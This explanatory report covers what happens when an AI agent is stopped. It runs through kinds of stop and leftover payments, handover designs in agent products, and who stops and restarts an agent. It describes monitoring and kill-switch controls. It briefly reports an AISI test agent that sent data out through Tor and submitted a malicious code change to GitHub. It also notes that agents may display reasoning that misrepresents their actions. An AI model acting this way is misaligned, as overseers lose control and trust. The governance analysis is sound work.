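# Who takes over when an AI agent is stopped, and who is responsible

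## What does stopping an AI agent leave unfinished?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it use tools, accounts and files over many steps. Organisations use agents to answer customers, change software, update records and pay bills. An agent may stop before it has finished because a person or an automatic rule halts it, or because it pauses to ask for help. People then have to find out what it has done, finish or undo the work, and decide whether to let it run again.

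Suppose a company gives an agent 200 supplier invoices to pay. For each one, the agent checks the invoice against the order, sends a payment instruction to the company's bank, and marks the invoice as paid once the bank confirms. When the agent stops, it has paid 120 invoices and sent instructions for another 15 that the bank has not confirmed. It has not started on the remaining 65.

Stopping the agent leaves the task unfinished. The 65 untouched invoices are still due on their original dates. The 15 unconfirmed ones are harder to deal with because nobody at the company knows whether the bank has paid, held or rejected them. A clerk who pays all 15 again may pay some suppliers twice, but doing nothing may leave some unpaid. Even the 120 confirmed payments are settled only if the agent was working properly. If the company stopped it because it had been copying bank details from forged invoices,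 those 120 become the most urgent and the 65 can wait.

### The parts of an agent

New Business describes AI agents as tools that can plan, make decisions and act on a user's behalf. An agent is built around a model, which takes in the task and the record of the work so far and produces the next step. A program carries out that step, for example by opening a file or calling a bank's payment system, and passes the result back to the model, which produces the next one. The program needs credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and logged-in sessions that let it into other systems. It may also keep notes in a memory, start sub-agents that each take on part of the work, and leave instructions for other systems to carry out later.

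These parts are rarely all in one place. The provider, the company that supplies the AI system, often runs the model on its own servers. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, holds the accounts and the data. In the payment example, a third party, the bank, runs the system that moves the money. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes a similar point about the most powerful AI systems, which run across many computers and so can't be shut down by unplugging one machine. An opinion piece in Gulf News points out that a provider's control over its own service doesn't extend to copies of a model that other people run independently.

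### Four kinds of stop

A stop is any event that halts an agent's work. In practice the word covers at least four different actions.

- **Pausing** holds the program where it is, so that it can carry on later from the same point.
- **Ending the process** closes the program. Anything it had not saved is lost, which matters a good deal if someone later restarts it and it repeats a step.
- **Withdrawing credentials** leaves the program running but locks it out of the accounts it was using.
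- **Cutting network access** leaves the program and its credentials in place and blocks its connections. There may be two of these to block, one to the outside systems on which the agent acts and another to the model that chooses its steps.

*Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI* is interim advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on computer security. Formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC published the advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had done things that nobody sanctioned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Its central demand on stopping agents is that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" at once when someone detects or reports an incident, which Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*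 also reproduces. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC also warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and break the link between the agents and the infrastructure running the model.

The effect of cutting an agent's network connection depends on how the organisation set the agent up. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists the four levels of network restriction in the NCSC's advice. The agent can reach the whole internet at level 1, an approved list of destinations at level 2, and only the model's own service at level 3. At level 4 it has no outside connection, because the model runs inside the same sealed environment, or sandbox, as the agent. Cutting a level 3 agent's only connection stops it from getting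 new decisions from the model. A level 4 agent can do less harm to begin with, but because it has no outside connection to cut, someone has to pause it or end its process to stop it from altering files inside the sandbox.

Several of the NCSC's other recommendations are mostly about prevention, but they also make it easier to clean up after a stop. Turner reports that each agent should have an identity separate from any human user's, and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. Staff can then shut out one agent without shutting out a colleague, and any credentials they forget to withdraw soon expire. Organisations should also keep transcripts of what the agent did alongside the access and network logs, where possible in a form that nobody can alter afterwards. Without these records, the clerk with 15 unconfirmed payments can only ask the bank about them. The NCSC also suggests that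 organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours, when more people are there to watch.

### What outlasts the stop

Five things commonly remain after an agent is stopped. The table shows what happens to each under the four kinds of stop if nobody takes further action. The entries are based on how such systems usually work, and a particular product may behave differently.

| Left over | After a pause | After ending the process | After withdrawing credentials | After cutting network access |
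|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment instruction already at the bank | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Usually goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Sub-agent running separately | Runs on unless the pause covers it | May run on | Runs on, but loses any account it reached with those credentials | Runs on, and loses its connections only if it sits behind the same barrier |
| Scheduled job on another system | Runs at its set time | Runs at its set time | Fails if it needs those credentials | Runs if its own system still has a connection |
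| The agent's credentials | Still valid | Valid until they expire | No longer valid | Still valid from elsewhere |
| Half-made change | Stays half made | Stays half made | Stays half made | Stays half made |

The payment example falls under the first row, in-flight actions, which the agent has begun or sent and whose outcome is unknown at the moment of the stop. Gulf News uses its own hypothetical payment to show that stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already passed to another system, so the business has to check whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. None of the four kinds of stop helps with that, because the instruction is now in the bank's system and the company would have to ask the bank.

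When an agent has sub-agents, staff may not know how many things they need to stop. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticizes a risk-management profile for AI agents from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, partly for treating a shutdown as the end of one entity. By the time an agent is stopped, it may have delegated parts of its task, handed out access keys and started parallel lines of work, and stopping it does not stop its sub-agents. If the payment agent had given the overseas invoices to a sub-agent, the count of 65 untouched invoices might be out of date within a minute of the stop. The Stanford piece favors layered controls, in which a stop also captures the agent's state and a separate control reverses its changes and isolates it. It makes an argument about design and does not measure how often sub-agents keep running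 after their parent agent is stopped.

Credentials remain after an agent is stopped because they are often stored outside it. Okta's *Threat Research* describes an example from Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff. To connect Copilot to an outside service, a customer must first supply a password, key or similar secret. Microsoft stores it on its servers, and Copilot uses it whenever a user's request calls for that service. Okta sells identity software and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the design is ordinary. Closing a session therefore does nothing to a stored secret. Somebody has to revoke it at the service that issued it or delete it where it is stored, and ideally do both.

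People are less likely to notice scheduled jobs and half-finished changes. The payment agent might have arranged for the bank to send ten instalments on the first of each month, or entered a new supplier's address but not yet its bank account. Neither would look like an emergency on the day the agent is stopped. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions. Such leftovers can easily lead to an unobserved failure, which is one that no responsible person has noticed or recognised as a failure.

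### What causes a stop

The cause affects both what remains and how much the people who step in already know.

A person who stops an agent usually has a reason, and can use it to decide what to check first. On 28 July 2026, automated security monitoring at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted a malicious code change to a real public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They declared a security incident, chose to stop all related evaluations rather than only the run at fault, and disabled internal access. Stopping the evaluations could not by itself withdraw the proposed change, because it was on a site that AISI does not run.

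Automatic rules can stop an agent faster than people can, but with less explanation. The simplest rules limit running time, spending or the number of actions. Others respond to suspicious behaviour. Axios reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI also has a rule that falls between an automatic decision and a human one. According to Gulf News, staff paged about the most severe monitoring alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

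The Stanford critique objects that simpler limits take effect too late. An agent can search, retrieve data, delegate and revise within a single cycle of work, so it has already made the important decisions by the time it crosses a threshold. If a rule halts the payment agent after 135 instructions, those 135 have already been sent. That is still better than 200, and the objection supports placing some checks before the action, as the critique recommends, more than it supports abandoning limits.

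Agents that stop to ask for help tend to leave the least work half-finished, because they can stop between actions. Turner reports that the NCSC wants an agent's instructions to set out when it should stop and seek human approval. The weakness is that the agent has to recognise when it has reached that point. The NCSC adds that on long tasks, a system that compresses its record of earlier work may lose an important constraint, so organisations may need to repeat critical instructions.

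How often each cause arises depends on how the organisation has people supervise the agent. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person's decision before certain actions. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises organisations to require explicit approval before an agent sends external emails or deletes data. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting while a person watches and may intervene. The NCSC also recognises a human out of the loop, where nobody reviews the work as it happens. A clerk in the loop would have approved each payment before it went out and would know something about all 135, while a clerk on the loop might have been watching a screen on which the first 120 looked fine.

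### Three jobs after the stop

Stopping the agent opens three jobs, and they need different knowledge.

The first task is to contain the agent's effects. Someone has to find its sub-agents, cancel its scheduled jobs, revoke its credentials and ask the bank to hold any payments that have not gone out. This is mostly work for technical staff, along with whoever has a contact at the bank.

Taking over the task comes next, or at the same time if invoices are falling due. A handover transfers control of a task from an agent to a person, and a takeover is the person's part in it, which is to understand the situation and act on it. The payment clerk starts with reconciliation, which means checking what the agent did against the records of the systems it acted on. She compares the 15 instructions with the bank's list and samples the 120 before starting on the 65. She needs to know about suppliers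 and due dates but may know nothing about sub-agents.

Someone then decides whether to restart, which means letting the stopped agent, or a replacement for it, act again. Gulf News says staff may first need to check unfinished transactions, correct records and find out whether scheduled work is still active, and that restarting before they finish could let unresolved problems continue. It also recommends settling in advance who may stop the activity and who may approve a restart. There are good reasons to give stop authority and restart authority to different people. An organisation wants many people to be able to stop a runaway agent, preferably "without a meeting", as Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx told Professional Security, but it probably wants far fewer to be able to restart it.

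The jobs can also conflict. Freezing the company's payment account helps contain the problem, but it also prevents the clerk from paying the 65. Restarting the agent quickly would clear the backlog, but it could repeat whatever went wrong. The NCSC's August advice, as Turner and Professional Security report it, covers limiting, watching and halting agents, and neither account mentions finishing the work. The main source on that is the Gulf News article, an opinion piece that reasons from a hypothetical case. Its logic is sound, but it isn't evidence of what companies do.

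### Duty, answerability and liability

Being responsible for an agent can mean three things, and a single mistake can involve all of them. Having a duty means that a job is yours to do, such as the clerk's job of checking the 15 payments against the bank's records. Having to answer for something means that others can require you to explain what happened and see that someone puts it right. If a supplier received its money twice, the finance director may have to explain that to the auditors, though she never touched the agent. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can make a person or company pay compensation or face a penalty. Liability may well fall on the company, and in some circumstances on the provider.

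Official advice so far mostly covers duties. In May 2026 the NCSC and partner agencies in other countries issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and the NCSC published its own accompanying advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists the questions to settle before deployment: who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The list does not include who finishes the task or who permits a restart. Security.NL's *Brits NCSC* reports that the NCSC also says people always remain responsible for the decision to deploy an agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences of its use. This principle rules out blaming the software but does not specify which people are responsible.

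An organisation can fill in every name on such a list and still have an accountability gap, where no one can make anybody explain a harm and put it right. Suppose one of the 15 suppliers is never paid. The manager listed as the agent's owner cannot see the bank's records, the engineer who stopped the agent did so correctly, and the provider's contract disclaims losses of this kind. Each may have carried out their assigned duty, even though the supplier still has no money. Philosophers use the narrower term "responsibility gap" for a harm that no one can fairly be held responsible for. The supplier's case need not be one, because the company could reasonably have given someone the job of chasing the payment and the access to do it, but it never did.

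## How do agent products hand control to a person?

The clerk in the payment example can finish the agent's work only if the software lets her take over. Agent products can hand control to a person in four ways. The agent can ask for approval before it acts, its user can interrupt it, the user can take over the browser or workspace it has been using, or the product can pass the job to a member of staff. Many products combine these methods, which differ in who receives control, how much that person can see, and what happens if nobody responds.

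### Approval before an action

With a human in the loop, the agent shows its user a proposed action and waits. The user can approve it, refuse it or, in some designs, edit the details, and then the agent continues.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains when the agent in ChatGPT Work, the company's current product for longer tasks, asks the user for permission. The agent has its own browser on a remote computer, which OpenAI suggests using for jobs such as reconciling invoices. It asks for confirmation in the chat before a payment, a booking or another step that would be hard to reverse. By default, it also asks before opening a website that is new to it. Users can relax this second check, but the two permissions are separate, so allowing the agent onto a bank's website doesn't approve a payment there.

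A user can close the laptop and the agent will keep working until it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. If nobody answers, it waits. OpenAI gives no time limit after which an unanswered request expires or goes to someone else. That hardly matters for a restaurant booking, but a request sent on Friday evening could hold up the company's remaining invoices until Monday.

OpenAI's previous product, ChatGPT agent, needed the user's input for steps such as a checkout. In some cases, though, it could proceed if the user gave no feedback, according to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, an academic catalogue of agent products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now says the product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work.

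The person approving sees whatever the developer put in the request. Sample code in *Interrupts*, part of LangChain's documentation for its agent-building framework LangGraph, asks for approval of an action with the details "Transfer $500" and no payee. A real request could easily give as little detail. The payment clerk would need the supplier's name and bank account, and ideally a warning if the account had changed since the last invoice.

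Makers of coding agents have begun to move routine approvals from people to software. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running programs, used to ask the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would instead send actions to a classifier, a separate automated check for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. In an update of 22 October, Anthropic said that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default the following week. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

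Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has a similar check that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The explanation for a block goes to the agent first, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode. Under these designs, people get requests later than before, sometimes after the agent has tried other ways to get past the block. They have fewer decisions to make but more history to read before each one.

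### Interruption by the user

In an interruption, a person watching the agent notices a mistake or loses patience, and presses stop or types a correction. If nobody is watching, the agent continues. After an interruption, control goes to whoever has the session open, and they see only the agent activity that the product displays.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents disclosed about stopping and oversight. Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n had none, although they act autonomously. Some business platforms only let a company stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so halting a payment agent might also mean halting the one that answers customers. The browser agents Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet gave users no easy way to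 step in once a task had begun.

Public information about what users can see is less complete. Ten of the 30 agents show a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, and six show a summary of the reasoning but not the detailed actions. For many business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor an individual run. This gap is serious because on at least six platforms an event such as a new email can start an agent with no person involved. Breeze requires approval by default when a business sets up an agent, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

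These findings cover only what is documented. The researchers tried out interfaces where they could but did not test how the agents behaved. When they asked companies for corrections, they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A product in the group of four may therefore have an undocumented stop button, and a documented button in the group of 20 may leave sub-agents running. The catalogue also ends at 31 December 2025. Since then, OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent and Anthropic has changed Claude Code's default.

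Five of the 30 agents have some form of "watch mode", which is meant to ensure that someone is there to interrupt. As of June 2026, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser paused on certain sensitive sites to check that the user was watching. Stopping when the user is absent is safer than continuing unwatched, provided the product can detect whether the user is paying attention.

### Takeover of the browser or workspace

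In the narrower sense used for agent products, a takeover gives the user the agent's own working environment, with the same page open. When the agent in ChatGPT Work gets stuck, it asks the user to take over the remote browser. Users can also ask for control, and receive a link that works on a phone or a computer. They see the live page and can follow the agent's progress in the conversation, which is much more than a typical approval request shows. If nobody takes over, the agent stays stuck, and the website may log the user out, as banks commonly do with idle users.

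The user also takes over briefly to sign in. When the agent reaches a supported login page, it pauses and the user enters a username, a password and any security code in a secure form. OpenAI says these details go straight to the remote browser and that the model cannot see the username or password. The agent then works in the signed-in session, which stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

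Returning control to an agent can be harder than taking it, because the agent may not know what the person did. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI captured no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which protected passwords but left a gap in the agent's record of the work. When the user handed back control, the agent tried to continue from its earlier state, and sometimes had to set up the run again or ask the user to step in again. On its page about the current browser, OpenAI doesn't explain how the agent catches up. If the payment clerk takes over, pays one overdue supplier and hands the browser back, that supplier's invoice may still be on the agent's list of things to pay unless the agent checks the bank's list again or she tells it what she did.

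### Escalation to a staff queue

In the first three arrangements, control usually goes to the person who set the task. Customer-service agents must instead hand control to an employee, who may never have seen the conversation, because the customer cannot take over the company's side of it. Typically the customer asks for a person, or a rule flags the conversation, and the product puts it in a shared inbox. An employee opens it, reads the history and replies. If nobody picks it up, the customer waits, and how long depends on the company's staffing and on-call rules.

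When a person takes over a conversation, the product must stop the agent from replying and record who now has the conversation. At first respond.io, a messaging product for businesses, did neither reliably. On its public roadmap, Teo, in *AI Agent*, asked for a way to take over a conversation at once. Employees had to select their own names from a list of assignees, and the agent would still answer the last message that had arrived before the change. Another user asked for the product to reassign a conversation automatically to whoever took it over. The reply on the roadmap confirmed that the conversation stayed with the original assignee, human or AI, unless someone changed it by hand. The inbox could therefore still show the AI as being in charge while an employee was dealing with the customer.

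The company has since merged the two requests and marked them complete. Employees can now take over with one click, which stops the agent from responding. This solves the first problem, but the announcement doesn't mention the assignee, so the second may remain.

Chatfuel, another customer-messaging product, makes it easy for employees to take over. According to Chatfuel's *How to Stop AI During Active Conversations*, the agent stops at once when an employee assigns the conversation to themselves or simply replies, even directly from WhatsApp or Instagram. Chatfuel lists "No notification needed" as a feature of the process but doesn't specify whether it means notifying the customer, a manager or colleagues. Stopping the agent quickly is useful when it is giving a customer bad advice. But an employee who types "one moment" on a phone also takes over the conversation, perhaps without realising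 it, and nobody else has to be told.

Chatfuel's current instructions are also ambiguous about how a chat returns to the agent. According to them, the agent will not re-engage unless someone reactivates it, but a timeout also returns the chat to the agent after a period of inactivity, such as 30 minutes. These statements are consistent only if setting the timer counts as reactivation. The timeout keeps customers from being stranded when an employee stops responding. But it can also return a conversation to the agent whose poor answers caused the takeover, because of a setting someone chose before the conversation began.

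### Pausing, saving and resuming

People can take hours to respond, so the software must save the agent's place. LangGraph's documentation describes one method. A developer divides the agent's work into steps called nodes and puts a pause, called an interrupt, inside any node where a person should decide something.

1. The agent reaches the interrupt and LangGraph suspends the work.
2. A component called a checkpointer saves the agent's state, which in a live system should go into a database or other durable storage.
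3. LangGraph passes the developer's question to the surrounding application, which shows it to a person.
4. The work waits indefinitely.
5. The person's answer comes back with the same thread ID, the label that identifies the saved state. A new ID would start a fresh thread with nothing in it.
6. LangGraph restores the state and runs the interrupted node again from its beginning. This time the interrupt returns the person's answer and the node continues.

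Resuming is easy to get wrong because the paused node runs again from the top, repeating anything it did before the pause. LangChain warns that a node that creates a record before pausing will create a duplicate each time it resumes. If a node starts a smaller workflow and the pause happens there, that node also runs again from the top.

Suppose the payment agent's developer wrote one node that sends 15 payment instructions and then, because the bank has confirmed none of them, asks the clerk whether to continue. When she says yes, the node restarts from the beginning and sends all 15 instructions again. If the bank had accepted the first batch, it may now pay 15 suppliers twice, although the clerk agreed only to let the agent continue.

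LangChain recommends putting such actions after the interrupt, moving them into a separate node, or making them idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect. Asking the question before making the payments would prevent this accident. But if the connection failed after the bank received an instruction and before the company received the reply, the company would still not know whether the payment had gone through.

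Giving each payment a unique key deals with both cases, if the bank supports such keys. Before sending anything, the company's system creates and saves a key for each of the 15 payments, then sends it with the payment instruction. If a second instruction arrives with the same key, the bank rejects it as a duplicate or returns the result of the first. The company can then safely resend all 15, because the bank will pay only those it never received.

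This works only if the key stays the same when the node runs again. A node that generates a random key on each run would send 15 new keys after the restart, and the bank would treat the instructions as 15 new payments. Building the key from the invoice number avoids this, though an invoice paid in instalments needs a separate key for each instalment. The company also has to know how long the bank stores the keys.

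Handover can also lead to duplicate payments. While the agent is paused, the clerk may pay three of the 15 through the bank's website. Her payments don't carry the agent's keys, so the bank would have no reason to reject the agent's instructions to pay the same three again. Someone has to enter her payments in the agent's records before the restart, because LangGraph restores the state saved at the pause, which doesn't include them. The keys only stop the agent from paying an invoice twice, so it could still pay a forged one.

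The same precautions matter after an emergency stop. An interrupt pauses the work at a point the developer chose. But if someone ends the process while a node is halfway through the payments, the latest saved state may predate some of the payment instructions already sent to the bank.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people use some of these controls. The company analysed interactive Claude Code sessions, which it could follow from start to finish, and 998,481 separate tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.

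Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. This rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

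Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that experienced users give agents much more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic also mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input, and the settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action, which gave them fewer reasons to interrupt. The figures also don't show whether someone watched throughout or only glanced back at the right moment.

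In roughly one in seven interruptions, the person appears to take over the work. In a sample of 500,000, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the software, in 7% of cases, and had received enough help to continue alone in another 7%. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

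Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by requests for missing credentials or access (12%) and requests for approval (11%). Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

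Customers' own agents appeared to get less human oversight on harder tasks. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude, which Anthropic used to classify the calls, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. However, Anthropic could not see reviews that took place later in customers' own systems.

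All of this evidence comes from one provider over a few months in late 2025 and early 2026, and the detailed results on approvals and interruptions come from a tool that people use overwhelmingly for software. A clerk checking a payment has no test comparable to a programmer running code to see whether it works, and may need the same records that the agent used.

Anthropic's August figures suggest why it changed the default. Users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of its plans. Many of those approvals may be sensible, since most prompts concern routine commands, but some are probably due to inattention. In a trial run by the company, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The programmer Simon Willison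 agrees that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but points to the 11% it let through. Approval rates from before August are a poor guide to how users supervise Claude Code now, because people still did most of the checking then.

### Should regulators require these controls?

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that regulators should set rules for the controls that users see. They reason that a control on the screen needs a system that supports it, so a law that requires a takeover button also obliges the developer to build an agent that can give up control. Governments already regulate interfaces, for instance by requiring marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button and websites to ask for privacy consent.

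Three of the researchers analysed 22 agent systems and grouped their features into six patterns that a regulator could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent and taking over its work
- watch mode for sensitive environments
- rules that users can write for their own agents
- a memory that users can inspect and edit
- a display showing whether the agent is in a sandbox and whether the sandbox is sound

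Several of these patterns make products easier to use, so developers have good commercial reasons to offer them without a law. Feng and colleagues want rules anyway, because a developer could later remove a feature for convenience, under market pressure or after user testing. They would start with the patterns developers have least reason to provide, such as the condition of the sandbox. National AI safety institutes and independent evaluators would check that the controls work.

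Feng and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. An interrupted agent might abort at once or finish its current step, and someone has to design a safe way to undo its recent actions. Watch mode can require the user's attention too often, and a user in front of the screen may not be concentrating. The reasoning an agent displays may not match the process that produced its actions, and the agent might even nudge its user towards approval.

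In its February study, Anthropic objects more generally that it is too early to mandate particular patterns of interaction, and that a duty to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor and intervene. Anthropic has an interest in flexible rules because it would be subject to them, but its data do show users moving away from step-by-step approval. The objection is weaker against a duty to provide stop and takeover controls, because people can't intervene effectively without them. Some agents in the index have no documented stop option, which suggests that the market may not supply these controls everywhere.

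Interface rules are least effective when nobody has the interface open. An agent that starts when an email arrives and works in the background may have no user present to press even a prominent button. When someone is present, the control may still show little about the state of the work. Of the six patterns, the visible record of actions would help the payment clerk most when she takes over, because it would show her which 15 instructions to check with the bank.

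## Who in an organisation stops, takes over and restarts an agent?

Organisations tend to divide the work of stopping an agent, taking over its tasks and restarting it among five roles, although in a small company one person may fill several. The payment clerk can read a record of the agent's actions but probably can't revoke its credentials, and the engineer who can revoke them may not know which suppliers will stop delivering if they are paid late.

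### The usual roles

The business owner is the manager in charge of the workflow that the agent carries out. For the payment agent, that would be the head of accounts payable, who decides which invoices the agent may pay and when it must refer one to a person. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make argues that an AI workflow without a named owner shouldn't be running. ITPro adds that the owner needs the authority to change or suspend the workflow. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoicing software, would hold the executive who approved the agent's role responsible for that role. She would hold an employee who reviews one exception responsible only for the decision he was really able to make. Hvizdalova and Wilczek both work for companies that sell business software, and their opinions don't show how many companies have such owners.

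Companies can easily name the wrong person. The University of Georgia's *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?* suggests that responsibility for agents working across several departments probably falls to the chief information officer, who doesn't run those departments. That officer could switch off the payment agent but couldn't tell an accounts clerk to come in on Saturday and pay the 65 remaining invoices.

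The technical operator looks after the agent day to day, including its settings, credentials and logs, and is the person most likely to know about its sub-agents and scheduled jobs. The on-call responder is whoever is on the rota when an alert arrives. Monitoring software "pages" the responder, usually by setting off an alarm on their phone. At night, the responder may be an engineer who has never worked on the payment agent.

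An incident commander takes charge when a problem needs several people. In Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of its published guide to running large online services, the commander tracks the whole situation, assigns jobs and keeps any job not given to someone else. One operations team makes all the changes to the system, so that colleagues don't undo each other's repairs. Someone else handles planning, which includes recording how the system differs from its normal state so that staff can restore it later. For the payment agent, that record would list every credential revoked and every payment held. PagerDuty, which makes software for alerting on-call staff, trains commanders in its *Incident Response* course to leave the repairs to others.

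Finally, the restart approver decides whether the agent may act again. Companies can overlook this role because the approver has nothing to do until the emergency seems to be over.

### Why many people can stop an agent and few can restart it

It makes sense to let a clerk stop the payment agent on suspicion alone. A false alarm costs the company some time and delays a few invoices. But if she hesitates when she is right, the agent may pay dozens more forged invoices, and the bank may never recover the money. Google's later chapter, *Incident Response*, lists declaring incidents "early and often" as a basic principle.

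A restart takes more knowledge, because someone has to know what went wrong, whether the repair works, which payments went through and what the clerk has since paid by hand. Few people can see all of that, and some of them have reasons to be optimistic. The head of accounts payable wants the backlog cleared, and the engineer wants to believe the repair worked. An approver who doesn't run the agent can ask each of them for evidence. She could also require a dry run, in which the agent proposes payments without sending them and software checks the proposals against what the agent is allowed to do. Stanford Law School recommends this kind of check, though as a routine safeguard rather than a condition for restarting.

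If only the finance director can restart the agent and every stop means a two-day wait, clerks will become reluctant to stop it. One solution is to let the reason for the stop determine who can approve the restart. The clerk could resume the agent herself after a routine pause, such as a question about a missing purchase order. The finance director would have to decide after a suspected fraud, an unexplained action or a severe security alert.

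The case for stopping an agent freely also depends on its work. Invoices can usually wait until morning, but emergency calls can't, so the owner of an agent that routes them needs people ready to take the calls before letting everyone stop it.

### Responsibilities for the payment agent

The table gives one possible arrangement for the payment agent. The ten-minute limit is an example, and a company would set its own limit based on how fast its agent works and how much damage the agent could do.

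| Job | Who does it | Who covers an absence | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Any payment clerk, the technical operator or the on-call engineer | Anyone else on that list | Software pauses the agent ten minutes after a severe alert |
| Shut off sub-agents, scheduled jobs and credentials | Technical operator | On-call engineer, using written instructions | The page goes to a second engineer, then to the head of IT |
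| Ask the bank to hold payments | Head of accounts payable | A deputy whom the bank already recognises | The on-call engineer calls the bank's fraud line |
| Lead the response | On-call engineer, until someone else accepts command | Next engineer on the rota | The current leader stays in charge |
| Check the 135 instructions and pay the 65 untouched invoices | Payment clerk | A second clerk with the same bank access | The head of accounts payable finds someone before the next due date |
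| Approve a restart | Finance director, once the operator and the clerk have signed off | A named deputy who does not run the agent | The agent stays off |

If nobody answers a page about stopping or restarting the agent, the safe default is for it to pause or stay off. But the unpaid invoices fall due whether or not anyone answers, so the page about them has to be escalated until it reaches someone who can assign staff.

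Deputies also need to be set up to do the job. A deputy with no login at the bank can't check the 15 unconfirmed payments, and one the bank has no record of can't ask it to hold them. The company can easily find such gaps by having the deputies do the job once on a normal working day. ITPro similarly advises businesses to test how quickly they can withdraw an agent's authority.

A smaller problem is that paging software commonly stops calling other people once a responder presses "acknowledge". If that responder then falls back asleep, there may be nobody handling the alert. The ten-minute clock in the table should therefore keep running until somebody pauses the agent or records a reason for leaving it on.

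### How command passes from one person to another

Some incidents last longer than a shift. Suppose an engineer named Priya stops the payment agent at four on Friday afternoon and has to leave at six. If she writes "Tom has this now" in the company chat and goes home, Tom may be on a train with no signal and not see the message. Priya then thinks Tom is in charge while Tom thinks she still is, so nobody is handling the incident.

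Google's procedure prevents this by requiring the incoming commander to accept the role. Priya calls Tom and briefs him until he understands the situation. She tells him explicitly that he is now the incident commander and asks whether he agrees. She stays on the call and remains in charge until he gives a firm acknowledgement. The people working on the incident are then told that Tom is leading it. A written reply can replace the spoken acknowledgement if Tom writes it himself after reading the briefing, but an automatic "delivered" or "read" receipt can't.

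The briefing depends on a good record. Google says the commander's most important responsibility is to keep a live incident document. Several people should be able to edit it at once, and it can be messy as long as it works and has the most important information at the top. For the payment agent, the top might read: "Agent stopped 16:02. Credentials revoked 16:10. Bank has not answered about 15 payments. Nobody has started on the 65." Google also warns against depending on the software you are trying to fix, so an organisation dealing with a misbehaving agent should keep the document where the agent can't read or edit it.

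Commanders use the same question to settle arguments about rank. PagerDuty prepares its commanders to ask a senior executive who joins a call and starts giving orders whether she wishes to take command. If she says yes, she has accepted command in front of everyone and has to run the response. If she says no, the commander carries on.

Chatfuel's process is much looser, since a person takes over by replying. That is fine for one customer's question about a delivery, where the history fits on a screen. But a person taking over 200 half-processed invoices needs the briefing, and her colleagues need to know that she has accepted the handover.

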